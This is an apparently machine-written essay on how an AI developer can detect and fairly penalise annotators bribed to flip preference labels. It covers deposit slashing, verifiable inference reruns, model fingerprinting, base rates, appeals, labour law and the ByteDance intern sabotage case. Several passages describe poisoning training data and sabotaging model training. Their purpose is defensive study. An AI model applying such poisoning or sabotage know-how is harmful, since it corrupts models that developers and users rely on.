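A developer that holds three weeks of an annotator's pay needs a rule for when it may keep the money. Some breaches leave proof that anyone can check, while others leave only a pattern of answers that honest people rarely produce. Blockchain designers had to distinguish these two kinds of evidence early on, because a program that confiscates deposits automatically can act only on proof it can check itself.

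### What other people can see

Eigen Labs, a company that builds deposit systems on the Ethereum blockchain, sorts faults into three classes in its whitepaper *EIGEN* (2024). One class is objective faults, which anyone can prove by calculation. For example, if a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures are the proof.

An intersubjective fault has no such proof, but any two reasonable observers would agree it happened. Suppose an operator that reports market prices announces that one bitcoin is worth one dollar. The blockchain cannot check the market price, but everyone who looks it up will know the report is wrong.

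Only the victim can see faults in the third class. If several computers each store a piece of a customer's secret and then pool the pieces to reveal it, the customer knows what happened, but an outsider cannot tell whether the computers leaked the secret or the customer is lying. In a blog post about the whitepaper, Eigen Labs adds subjective "faults", on which observers need not agree, such as a bad choice of the best restaurant in New York.

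| Case | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator signs two different answers to the same task | Objective | The two signed messages |
| A company skips part of a computation that a customer paid for | Objective if a rerun gives exactly the same result, otherwise less certain | A rerun |
| An annotator who must explain her choices types random letters | Intersubjective | Anyone can read them |
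| An annotator's preference labels favour one company's products | Subjective | A pattern across many labels |

It is harder to prove that a label is biased than that a secret was leaked. The secret's owner at least knows about the leak, but a developer that buys a biased label does not know it is biased, and only the annotator knows whether the bias was deliberate.

A developer can avoid having to prove bad faith by penalising something easier to check, such as a low score on gold questions. If it publishes a hash of the questions and their answers before the work starts, anyone can later confirm that an annotator got only 39 of 50 right. The contract can then charge her $741 for that score. But the developer cares about the score only as a sign of corruption, and honest annotators sometimes get 39 too. An annotator who can't dispute her score can therefore still argue that the rule is unfair.

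### What a rerun can prove

One computer can check another's work by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. With language models, two honest runs usually differ slightly, often only in the last few digits, because the processors (GPUs) add up long lists of numbers in varying order and round as they go. Occasionally the difference is enough to change the next word.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that removes this variation. Each request fixes the model, the software versions, the type of GPU and the starting point for any random choices. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of both. For a set period, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware, which keeps the user's prompt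 private, and each member votes on whether the two answers match exactly. The operator loses its deposit if fewer than two-thirds of the committee find a match.

In tests on two computers with H100 GPUs, all 10,000 runs matched. No runs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so the operator and the committee must use the same type of GPU. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until Alves and colleagues required error-correcting memory. Without it, an honest operator with a bad memory chip would have appeared to be cheating. The 10,000 matching runs cannot rule out a mismatch rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, but that is still far below the error rate of any test of annotators.

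The voting rule is a bigger weakness. Because anything short of two-thirds approval counts against the operator, slightly more than a third of the committee can take an honest operator's deposit. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the verifiers' deposits. But verifiers receive a share of whatever the operator loses, which gives them a reason to vote against the operator.

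OVIG, Su and colleagues' scheme for checking outsourced training, allows for small differences in gradients (the adjustments that training calculates) because companies that train models often use different GPUs. Before the job starts, ten types of GPU run the same short stretch of honest training. Su and colleagues record how far the gradients differ and set the limit at three times those differences. The committee later fails any stretch whose gradients differ by more than this limit.

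No attack that Su and colleagues tried got past this check. But a failed check is now strong evidence of cheating rather than proof, because honest work can exceed the limit too. When they set the limit on one dataset and applied it to another, it rejected 1.1% of honest stretches. One failed stretch is enough for a penalty, so if rejections are independent, an audit of ten stretches would penalise an honest company 10.5% of the time instead of the assumed 0.5%.

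Su and colleagues' deterrence condition depends on how far the detection rate exceeds the false-rejection rate. If an audit catches half of all cheats, raising the false-rejection rate from 0.5% to 10.5% increases the minimum penalty by about a quarter. Some cheating leaves no visible trace in the gradients, and they do not claim to detect it. Its detection rate is no higher than the false-rejection rate, so no deposit is large enough to deter it.

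A rerun also cannot reveal corrupt training data. If bribed annotators flipped some labels, a company that trains on them exactly as instructed will produce a poisoned model and still pass every rerun.

Nor can anyone verify an annotator's label by repeating the process that produced it. She read two responses and formed an opinion, and no record contains everything that shaped that opinion. If the developer asks her again, she may honestly form a different one, and asking a colleague only shows what the colleague thinks. Checks have limits even when contributors supply answers generated by a shared model. The checks in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) stopped most kinds of poisoned answer but could not tell malicious padding from an honest answer that happened to be long.

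### Recognising a model by its answers

Gaia is a network on which people run language models on their own computers and sell access to them. All the computers in a group are supposed to run the same model, but an owner could save money by running a smaller one. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching such owners by comparing their computers' answers with those of the rest of the group.

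They put 20 factual questions to three models, 25 times each. Another model converted every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers lie close together. For each question, Yuan and colleagues averaged each model's answers and measured the distance between the averages. The two Gemma models were 0.156 apart on average, and the Llama model was about 0.31 from each of them. The answers of any one model varied by no more than 0.0062. Yuan and colleagues conclude that different models are easy to tell apart, with gaps 32 to 65 times the variation within a model. (Their own figures give 25 to 51 times.)

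The comparison makes the models look more distinct than they are. In the paper's formulas, the distance between two models combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers, whereas the variation is averaged per number. Measured the same way as the distances, the larger Gemma model's variation is about 0.17, slightly more than the gap between the two Gemma models. A single answer may therefore do little to distinguish the models, although an average of 25 answers is much more reliable. The largest gap came from the question "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?", which all three models presumably answered correctly, so the method seems to pick up style as well as content.

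Yuan and colleagues suggest that the network might confiscate the deposits of malicious owners, but they did not run the same model on many honest computers to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often an honest computer looks like an outlier. They note that different hardware, heavy load or a minor update might affect the results. The method also assumes that most computers in a group are honest.

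Gaia's case is borderline because the evidence is statistical, but whether a computer ran the right model is a question of fact that a rerun under controlled conditions could settle. Gaia could use unusual answers to decide which computers to check and confiscate deposits only after a rerun. A developer that suspects an annotator of insincerity has no equivalent test to run.

### Majority votes and token forks

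No program can prove that an annotator's explanation is gibberish, so somebody has to read it and decide. A system can penalise whoever disagrees with the majority, as TRUST does, or appoint a committee to decide. Eigen Labs rejects both, because a dishonest majority or committee could take honest people's deposits.

Votes work well when reviewers are usually right and make mistakes independently. If each of five reviewers is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if most reviewers share a taste that the annotator does not, and each has a 40% chance of judging her fairly, the majority judges her fairly only 32% of the time. A vote is therefore much better for judging an annotator who typed random letters than one who has an unpopular preference.

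Token forking is a defence against a dishonest majority. Suppose most of the people with deposits in a currency system collude to report false prices. A challenger creates a second version of the currency without the colluders' deposits, and destroys some of her own old tokens to show that she is serious. Everyone who might use the currency then chooses which version to accept, so the colluders cannot outvote them. If they choose the new version, the colluders' tokens become worthless, and the challenger gets her money back with a reward. If they ignore it, she loses what she destroyed.

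Forking is burdensome because every user has to examine the evidence and perhaps exchange tokens, and Eigen Labs calls it a "last-resort nuclear option". A fork must also remove a minimum share of all tokens, but the company had not set that minimum when it launched the currency. Under the whitepaper's licence, anyone can add a new version to the deposit system without permission, but only if it penalises more than half of the deposited tokens. If 10,000 annotators had equal deposits, the 100 bribed ones would hold 1% of the deposited tokens, far below that threshold.

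A fork also fails if honest people disagree about what happened, for example when a reported price is only slightly wrong. Eigen Labs calls this "intersubjective collapse". Preference labels would cause this problem constantly, because people who disagree about which response is better would also disagree about whether the annotator was at fault. The people judging the annotator would also need to see the evidence, so the developer would have to publish its gold questions and could not reuse them.

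### How many of those flagged are guilty

For most corrupt labels, then, the developer has only statistical evidence. In the running example, 28 of the 100 bribed annotators and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones fail the 50-question gold test, so only 22% of the 127 who fail were bribed.

It is easy to read the 1% false-penalty rate as a 99% chance that someone who failed is corrupt. But the 1% is the chance that an honest annotator fails, and the developer wants to know the chance that an annotator who failed is honest. To get from one to the other, it needs the base rate, the share of annotators who are corrupt to begin with:

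$$\frac{P(\text{corrupt}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{fail})}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\times\frac{P(\text{corrupt})}{P(\text{honest})}=28\times\frac{1}{99}$$

A failure multiplies the odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio, β/α, which is 28 here. But those odds started at only 1 to 99. In practice the developer does not know the base rate. If outsiders had bribed only ten annotators, about 3% of those who failed would be guilty, compared with about 76% if they had bribed 1,000.

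Kaplow (2024) examines how strong evidence should be when a penalty is meant to influence future behaviour, and he considers the contrast between the likelihood ratio and the probability of guilt central to understanding legal decision rules. The deterrence condition depends on α and β but not on the base rate, so a $742 penalty makes the $200 bribe unprofitable whether 1,000 annotators have received an offer or only one. If everyone refuses the bribe, the penalty still falls on the 1% of the workforce who fail the test, and all 100 of those people are innocent.

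Requiring more evidence protects honest annotators but lets more corrupt ones escape, so the penalty has to be larger. In the table below, bribed annotators take $200 every week, and each test result is independent of the others.

| Rule for a penalty | Bribed annotators penalised, of 100 | Honest annotators penalised, of 9,900 | Share of those penalised who are guilty | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
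| Fails one test | 28 | 99 | 22% | $741 |
| Fails three weekly tests out of three | 2 | 0.01 | over 99% | about $27,300 |
| Fails at least three weekly tests out of six | 22 | 0.2 | 99% | about $5,470 |
| Fails one test, then a 200-question test the next week | 24 | 1 | 96% | about $1,700 |

The last rule looks best. Only the 127 people who failed the first test need to take the second, which uses the earlier cutoff of 169 correct answers. Three or four weeks of withheld pay would cover the penalty.

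But independence is a strong assumption. Repeating a test rules out bad luck, but someone who fails because of an unusual view will fail again for the same reason. Suppose 50 of the honest annotators fail every week because they understand the instructions differently from the people who chose the gold answers. Penalising anyone who fails three times in a row would then catch two bribed annotators and those 50, so only 4% of the people penalised would be guilty. A developer that had assumed independence would be more than 99% sure that each of them was guilty.

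### Group statistics and tests of a person's own work

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether a court may hold someone liable on statistics alone. In a well-known example from L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and the organiser issued no tickets. The chance that any particular spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, so the organiser could apparently win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

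*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar puzzle about a bus that causes harm. Courts would accept a witness who says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, even if she is right only 70% of the time. They would usually refuse to hold the company liable if the only evidence were that it owns 70% of the buses in the area, although the probability is the same.

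Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a property they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

They do not think courts should care about Sensitivity for its own sake, and the later *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* calls the preoccupation with knowledge "knowledge-fetishism". Their main argument is about incentives. If the organiser can sue every spectator, someone deciding whether to pay at the gate has no reason to pay, because she will lose the case either way. In the deterrence condition, β and α are then both 1, and a penalty of any size has no effect.

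The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose a recruiter supplied 100 of them, and a leaked payment record shows that 60 took bribes but does not name them. If the developer penalised all 100, it would be right 60% of the time, compared with 22% for a single gold test. But an annotator who expects to lose her money because of her colleagues has no reason to refuse a bribe. The gold test does deter her, because her own answers affect whether she passes.

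In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) also treat incentives as separate from accuracy. They point out that a legal system could encourage bad behaviour even if it reliably penalised the guilty and spared the innocent.

Ross, however, argues that justice sometimes demands relying on bare statistics in civil cases, even with a substantial risk of error, and draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence. If a drug makes a common illness more common, individual patients may never be able to prove that the drug caused theirs. The incentive argument seems to support Ross here, because the company can change the statistics by making a safer drug. Similarly, a developer could reasonably penalise the recruiter for its 60 corrupt annotators, since the recruiter chose all 100 and could have supervised them.

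Others dispute the role of Sensitivity. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that objections unrelated to accuracy do not neatly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. Michael Pardo argues that the law should instead look for Safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) and doubt that Safety matters here.

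The choice between Sensitivity and Safety matters to annotators. A failed gold test is fairly good evidence by the standard of Sensitivity, because an honest annotator would have passed 99% of the time, but it looks poor by the standard of Safety, because 78% of the people who fail are honest. A developer that wants to deter corruption without punishing the innocent has reason to want evidence that meets both standards.

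A test of someone's own work can have the same flaw as a group statistic. The 50 annotators who read the instructions differently will fail whether or not they take a bribe. For them, as for the spectators at the rodeo, β and α are both 1, so the penalty gives them no reason to refuse it.

### When a statistical finding is enough

The developer should publish the rule before the work starts, including the number of gold questions, the pass mark and the penalty. Otherwise it could look through the results and choose a test that the annotator happened to fail. An honest annotator who faces 20 independent tests, each with a false-penalty rate of 1%, has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Publishing the rule helps a corrupt annotator aim just above the pass mark, but a rule cannot deter annotators who don't know about it.

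Eigen Labs recommends agreeing in advance how to handle doubtful cases, for example by setting a range of small price errors that can be penalized, but not automatically. For annotators, a score just below the pass mark could lead to another test, and only a much lower score would lead to an immediate penalty.

The developer also has to measure the false-penalty rate on real people. If a long shift or an unfamiliar subject lowers honest annotators' accuracy on gold questions from 90% to 85%, 12% of them will fail instead of 1%. The developer could test people it has good reason to trust, such as its own staff, but it would need a lot of them. Even if 300 people took the test and all passed, the developer could be only about 95% confident that the true false-penalty rate was below 1%.

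The evidence that raised a suspicion should not also be used to prove it, because some honest annotators will look suspicious by chance. The 200-question test provides fresh evidence if the annotator is still taking the bribe. If she has stopped, experts can re-label a random sample from the failed batch instead.

Before taking any money, the developer should look for innocent explanations. It can check the provenance record for a software fault or a dishonest intermediary, and see whether other people who used the same software version or the same translation of the instructions failed on the same questions. It can also check whether the contributor's mistakes are concentrated on one subject, which may point to an unusual view rather than random flipping.

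However, a poisoner who targets one subject leaves the same pattern, so the developer should not penalize a labeler for it without other evidence, such as a record of payments. The developer can still leave her labels on that subject out of training, or stop sending her questions about it, because neither requires proof that she was insincere.

The loss should depend on how certain the developer is. Eigen Labs would confiscate a deposit only for an action that is malicious "beyond reasonable doubt", and would not penalise operators who honestly ran faulty software. One failed test falls far short of that standard, but it could justify holding an annotator's pay for another week while the developer checks her work. A second failure on fresh questions, with no innocent explanation, could justify taking the $1,700, subject to appeal.

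Scaling down the penalty after one failure would not deter the bribed annotator. If the developer was 22% sure and so took 22% of $741, or $163, her expected loss would rise by only $44, and she would still take the $200 bribe.

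## Appeals, errors and the law

Of the 127 annotators who failed the 50-question gold test in the running example, only 28 had taken a bribe. Leaving all 127 batches out of training would cost the annotators nothing, but taking $1,700 from each would penalize 99 honest people. A fair procedure therefore starts with the measures that do the least harm if they are wrong, and collects more evidence before each harsher one.

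### From suspicion to penalty

The table below shows what such a procedure would cost for one weekly batch if reviewers cost $60 an hour, a gold question costs $5 to replace once an annotator has seen its answer, and 10 of the 25 people who fail a second test appeal.

| Step | Annotators | Cost for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the batch out of training | 127 | $500 in wages already spent | up to $63,500 |
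| Hold the batch's pay for a week | 127 | $1.92 in interest | $244 |
| Run a fresh test with 150 extra gold questions | 127 | $75 | $9,525 |
| Disclose the grounds | 25 | $240 | $6,000 |
| Hear the annotator | 25 | $120 | $3,000 |
| Have a second reviewer decide | 25 | $60 | $1,500 |
| Appeal to three outside reviewers | 10 | $540 | $5,400 |
| Compensate an annotator who wins | 1 | $500 | $500 |

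Apart from the lost labels, this comes to about $26,000, or half a percent of the week's wage bill.

The 127 batches contain 1.27% of all labels but 28% of the flipped ones (2,800 of 10,000). Excluding all 127 wastes the $49,500 spent on the 99 honest batches, so it is worthwhile if each of the 28 corrupt batches would otherwise do more than about $1,770 of harm. The developer can restore the batches of people who pass the second test.

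The developer has to run the second test before announcing anything, because an annotator who knew she was under suspicion could label honestly for a week and would then pass 99% of the time. If the developer already withholds everyone's pay for three or four weeks, it can run the test without alerting her. If her pay is already due, a week's delay costs her $1.92 at the 20% interest rate used earlier. The developer can easily reimburse that, but she may lose far more if her rent is due.

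About 25 people fail both tests, and 24 of them took the bribe. The developer should tell each of them her two scores, the pass mark, and which questions she got wrong. A bribed annotator gets about 36 of the 200 wrong, so replacing those questions accounts for most of the cost of disclosure. Giving her only the score would be cheaper, but she would have no specific errors to contest.

Showing an accused annotator the questions matters most if she has misunderstood the instructions. If 50 honest annotators understand them differently, as in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the 75 people who reach the hearing are innocent. A reviewer who hears the same explanation from dozens of them might notice that the instructions are at fault. Someone other than the accuser should decide the case, and should have access to the provenance record.

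The fresh test also saves money. Giving all 127 annotators a hearing after a single failure would cost around $38,000, while the second test and the 25 hearings that follow it would cost $20,000.

William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally as a ratio, this means taking money only when the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or 91%. Two failed tests put the chance of guilt at 96%, but it drops to about 71% if outsiders bribed only ten annotators. This is another reason not to decide a case on the test result alone.

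### What an appeal costs and changes

Appeals clear some guilty people along with the innocent. If reviewers overturn one correct finding in ten, a bribed annotator's chance of losing her money falls from about 23.5% to 21%, and the minimum penalty needed to deter her rises from $1,700 to about $1,890.

An annotator who wins an appeal should get back more than the $1,700. She has gone without the money for weeks, spent time on her defence and perhaps missed work while her account was closed. Compensation also gives the developer a reason to avoid wrongful penalties. If it pays $500 for each one, it would owe about $500 per batch under the full procedure, compared with $49,500 if it penalised everyone who failed the first test.

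This works only if wrongly penalised people appeal. If one in four does, the developer bears only a quarter of the intended cost, and the payment would have to be $2,000 to have the same effect. But higher compensation also gives guilty people more reason to appeal.

### Challenge bonds and paid juries

A challenge bond discourages hopeless appeals. The annotator puts down an amount B, which she gets back if she wins and loses if she does not. If she expects to win with probability q, and winning brings back the penalty P with compensation C, then appealing pays when

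$$q(P+C) > (1-q)B$$

With a $1,700 penalty and $500 in compensation, a guilty annotator who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning will not appeal if the bond is above $244. With a $250 bond, an honest annotator who is 80% confident still expects to gain about $1,710 by appealing. But the formula depends on what the annotator believes, and an honest one who distrusts the reviewers may also put her chances at 10%, so she won't appeal either. Someone who has just lost $1,700 also may not have another $250. The developer could reduce this problem by taking the bond from pay it still holds.

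Some blockchain systems use bonds to find errors as well as to settle disputes. A claim stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, and the loser of the dispute pays the winner. When most claims are true, this saves a lot of checking but also makes checking unprofitable. If one claim in 100 is false and a successful challenge earns $500, inspecting a claim earns $5 on average, enough to pay for five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If the scheme deters false claims, the average reward for checking falls further.

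Kleros, a system on the Ethereum blockchain described in a 2019 white paper, uses paid juries to decide disputes. People deposit tokens for a chance to serve, and the system draws jurors at random, favouring those with larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and share what the minority loses. A party who is unhappy with the result can appeal by paying for a larger jury, which grows from three people to seven, then to 15.

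Paying jurors to agree with one another gives them little reason to read the case file. Suppose jurors gain $10 for voting with the majority and lose $10 otherwise, and 24 of the 25 accused annotators are guilty. If the other jurors judge correctly, a juror who always votes "guilty" without reading anything earns $9.20 per case on average. Careful reading could add at most 80 cents. If every juror reasons this way, they will all vote to convict the innocent annotator and still earn $10 each for that case.

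The developer could mix in old cases whose outcome it knows, as it mixes gold questions into a labelling queue. If it added 25 old cases in which the accused was innocent to the 25 real ones, always voting "guilty" would lose money on average, provided the developer scored the old cases against their known outcomes.

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a cheaper way to corrupt such a jury. A briber promises $21 to every juror who votes "innocent", payable only if the majority votes "guilty". A juror who votes "innocent" gains $10 if the majority does too. If the majority votes "guilty", she loses $10 but collects the bribe, for a net gain of $11. A juror who votes "guilty" gains $10 if the majority agrees and loses $10 if it doesn't. Voting "innocent" is at least as good whatever the others do, so everyone does it and the briber pays nothing. The attack works only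 if jurors believe the promise, which a smart contract can make credible.

Large token holders are a simpler problem. The betting site Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025 the holders ruled that Ukraine and the United States had agreed to a minerals deal, although no deal had been agreed. Press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to a single holder.

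Paying reviewers a fixed fee, with no share of the confiscated money, removes some of these incentives. Reviewers may still favour the developer if it chooses them and decides whether to rehire them. An independent body could appoint them from a list both sides accept, but its fees might exceed the amount at stake in a $1,700 dispute.

### What labelling platforms do now

Commercial labelling platforms generally withhold payment and close accounts instead of using deposits or juries. Amazon Mechanical Turk's agreement lets customers reject work that does not reasonably satisfy them. Prolific's rules are closer to a graduated procedure. In studies longer than five minutes, researchers can reject a participant for inattention only if the participant failed at least two attention checks.

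A platform that rejected any batch with a failed gold test would take $500 from each of the 99 honest annotators who failed, and still would not deter annotators from accepting the $200 bribe.

Whether annotators can challenge such treatment depends partly on whether they are employees. Workers sued the labelling company Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and its competitor Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. These cases concern wages and employment status rather than poisoning, but if courts decide that annotators are employees, much stricter rules on withholding pay will apply to them.

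### Limits from contract and wage law

Courts in common-law countries do not enforce every penalty that two parties agree on. Under the leading English authority, the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*, a clause is unenforceable if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the contract performed. In *ParkingEye*, a driver had overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour. The court upheld an £85 charge because the company had a legitimate interest in making people leave on time, even though his overstay had caused it no direct loss.

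A developer has an obvious interest in uncorrupted labels, so an English court could well enforce a $1,700 penalty for two corrupt batches that earned the annotator $1,000. The $74,074 penalty needed to deter a $20,000 bribe is 148 times the pay for a batch and would be much harder to defend.

American law leaves less room for deterrence. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, allows an agreed sum if it is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. The deterrence condition is based on the bribe and the detection rate, neither of which measures the developer's loss, so the developer would have to justify $1,700 differently. Replacing two batches costs $1,000, and the procedure above costs about $1,050 for each person penalised, which together exceed $1,700. However, a court might refuse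 to charge the penalised person for the investigation of innocent colleagues.

Calling the money a deposit does not necessarily avoid these rules. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), an appeal from Jamaica, a bank kept a 25% deposit after a buyer failed to complete a property purchase on time. The Privy Council ordered the bank to return it, less any damages the bank could prove, because the customary deposit was 10% and the bank had shown no good reason to ask for more.

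The English rule applies only to the consequences of breaking a contract. A developer could pay less for each batch and add a bonus for passing the gold test, so that an annotator who fails earns less but has not broken the contract. The incentive is the same, but courts look at what a clause does, not only at what the contract calls it.

Employees have further protection. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 bars an employer from deducting wages unless a law, the worker's contract or her prior written consent allows it. American federal law generally bars an employer from recovering its losses through deductions that push an employee's pay below the minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour, an employee who earns $500 for 40 hours of work must receive at least $290, so her employer can deduct at most $210. Several states set tighter limits. China's Labour Contract Law forbids employers to demand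 deposits from employees.

A developer can build a deposit by holding back three or four weeks' pay from independent contractors, but this is probably unlawful for most employees because they must receive their wages on regular paydays. For employees, the developer would have to rely more on bonuses, dismissal and better detection.

### Human decisions and written reasons

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people still have the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

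A program that confiscates $1,700 after two failed tests would probably fall under Article 22. In 2021 an Amsterdam court applied it to the ride-hailing company Ola, whose software had automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings. In 2023 the city's appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. A reviewer who approves all 25 penalties in ten minutes might not satisfy the law either.

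The EU Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further for people who find work through digital platforms. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. If the platform closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within a similar period, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

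This is close to the procedure above, and it would rule out a smart contract that took an annotator's deposit based only on a test score. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement from just before the national deadline, adds that platforms must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. A developer would presumably have to disclose that it uses gold questions, but not which ones.

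Labelling companies could easily fall within the directive. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers any service that organises paid work at a customer's request, operates at least partly online, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The work may be online, and the company may be based outside the EU as long as people do the work in the EU. A vendor that hires annotators in Italy through a website and scores them automatically seems to meet every condition.

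The directive also presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform must then prove otherwise, and that for existing contracts the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026. Detailed instructions, weekly quotas and constant testing look like control. The more closely a vendor checks an annotator's work to justify penalties, the stronger her claim to be an employee, and the vendor may not be allowed to withhold an employee's wages.

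EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report relaying EUobserver's count, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany, and noted that France's labour minister had admitted the country would be late.

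The delay matters because a directive does not directly bind private companies. An annotator in Germany generally cannot enforce the new rights against a vendor until Germany passes a law, though the European Commission can take the government to court and seek fines. The GDPR is a regulation, so it already applies in every member state. Until countries pass their national laws, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more useful protection for many annotators, but it covers only decisions that are fully or almost fully automated.

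### Lawsuits and criminal charges

A developer can sue for more than it holds in deposits, and a criminal court can send someone to prison. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu. It accused him of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt his team's model training because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance had dismissed him that August.

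ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university. An insider quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the company went to court because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming other interns. In November 2024 it asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the claim as unusually large for a case against an intern. ByteDance said its official projects had not suffered.

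The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim in tort (the law of wrongful harm) and did not order an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Tian must give up his wages on top of the 500,000 yuan. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he must pay that sum and forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus the company's legal costs, which suggests that it includes the wages.

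The evidence against Tian came from code, login records and files rather than a failed gold test. According to a document that former colleagues circulated in October 2026, the team found altered data-loading code on one machine on 30 July 2024, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found files in his personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. These claims come from his accusers, three of whom put their names to the document, and are not findings of the court. Tian disputes the scale. He says he used a program written with GPT to stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, while his accusers describe four months of disruption to two projects.

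Login records and files are evidence that a particular person did a particular thing, so their value does not depend much on how many other interns were saboteurs. They can mislead, for example if someone else used Tian's account, but investigators can check for that in other records, and Tian has since admitted interfering. With a preference label, the vendor already knows who gave it, but not whether she gave it honestly.

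ByteDance had good evidence of who did it, but was awarded only one-sixteenth of the loss it claimed. An agreed penalty would spare a developer from proving the exact damage. It would also be faster, as this case was still unresolved more than two years after the events. The dispute does not seem to have ruined Tian's career. By October 2026, investors had put almost $30 million into his new AI company, at a valuation of $200 million.

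Criminal law can punish much more severely. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes what it calls Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. In September 2024 an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang used old login details to enter a server cluster that his department no longer had permission to use. He ran a command that deleted another department's files, including models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff traced it to his computer, and it affected about 89 terabytes of data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal in June 2026.

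Laws against damaging computer systems may fit a bribed annotator badly, because she uses her own account to do the kind of task the vendor assigned, whereas Wang left a command, a login and a running process. Bribery law fits better in some countries. Britain's Bribery Act 2010, for instance, covers bribes to private employees and carries up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor would then focus on the payment and the agreement behind it, and could use bank records or messages to prove them without having to prove which labels were insincere.

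The same records would help a developer that only wants to keep a deposit, but the developer usually has no power to obtain them. A court can order a bank to hand over a customer's records, and the police can search a phone. Neither is likely over one $200 bribe, although a case involving 100 annotators and an outside organiser might interest the courts or the police.
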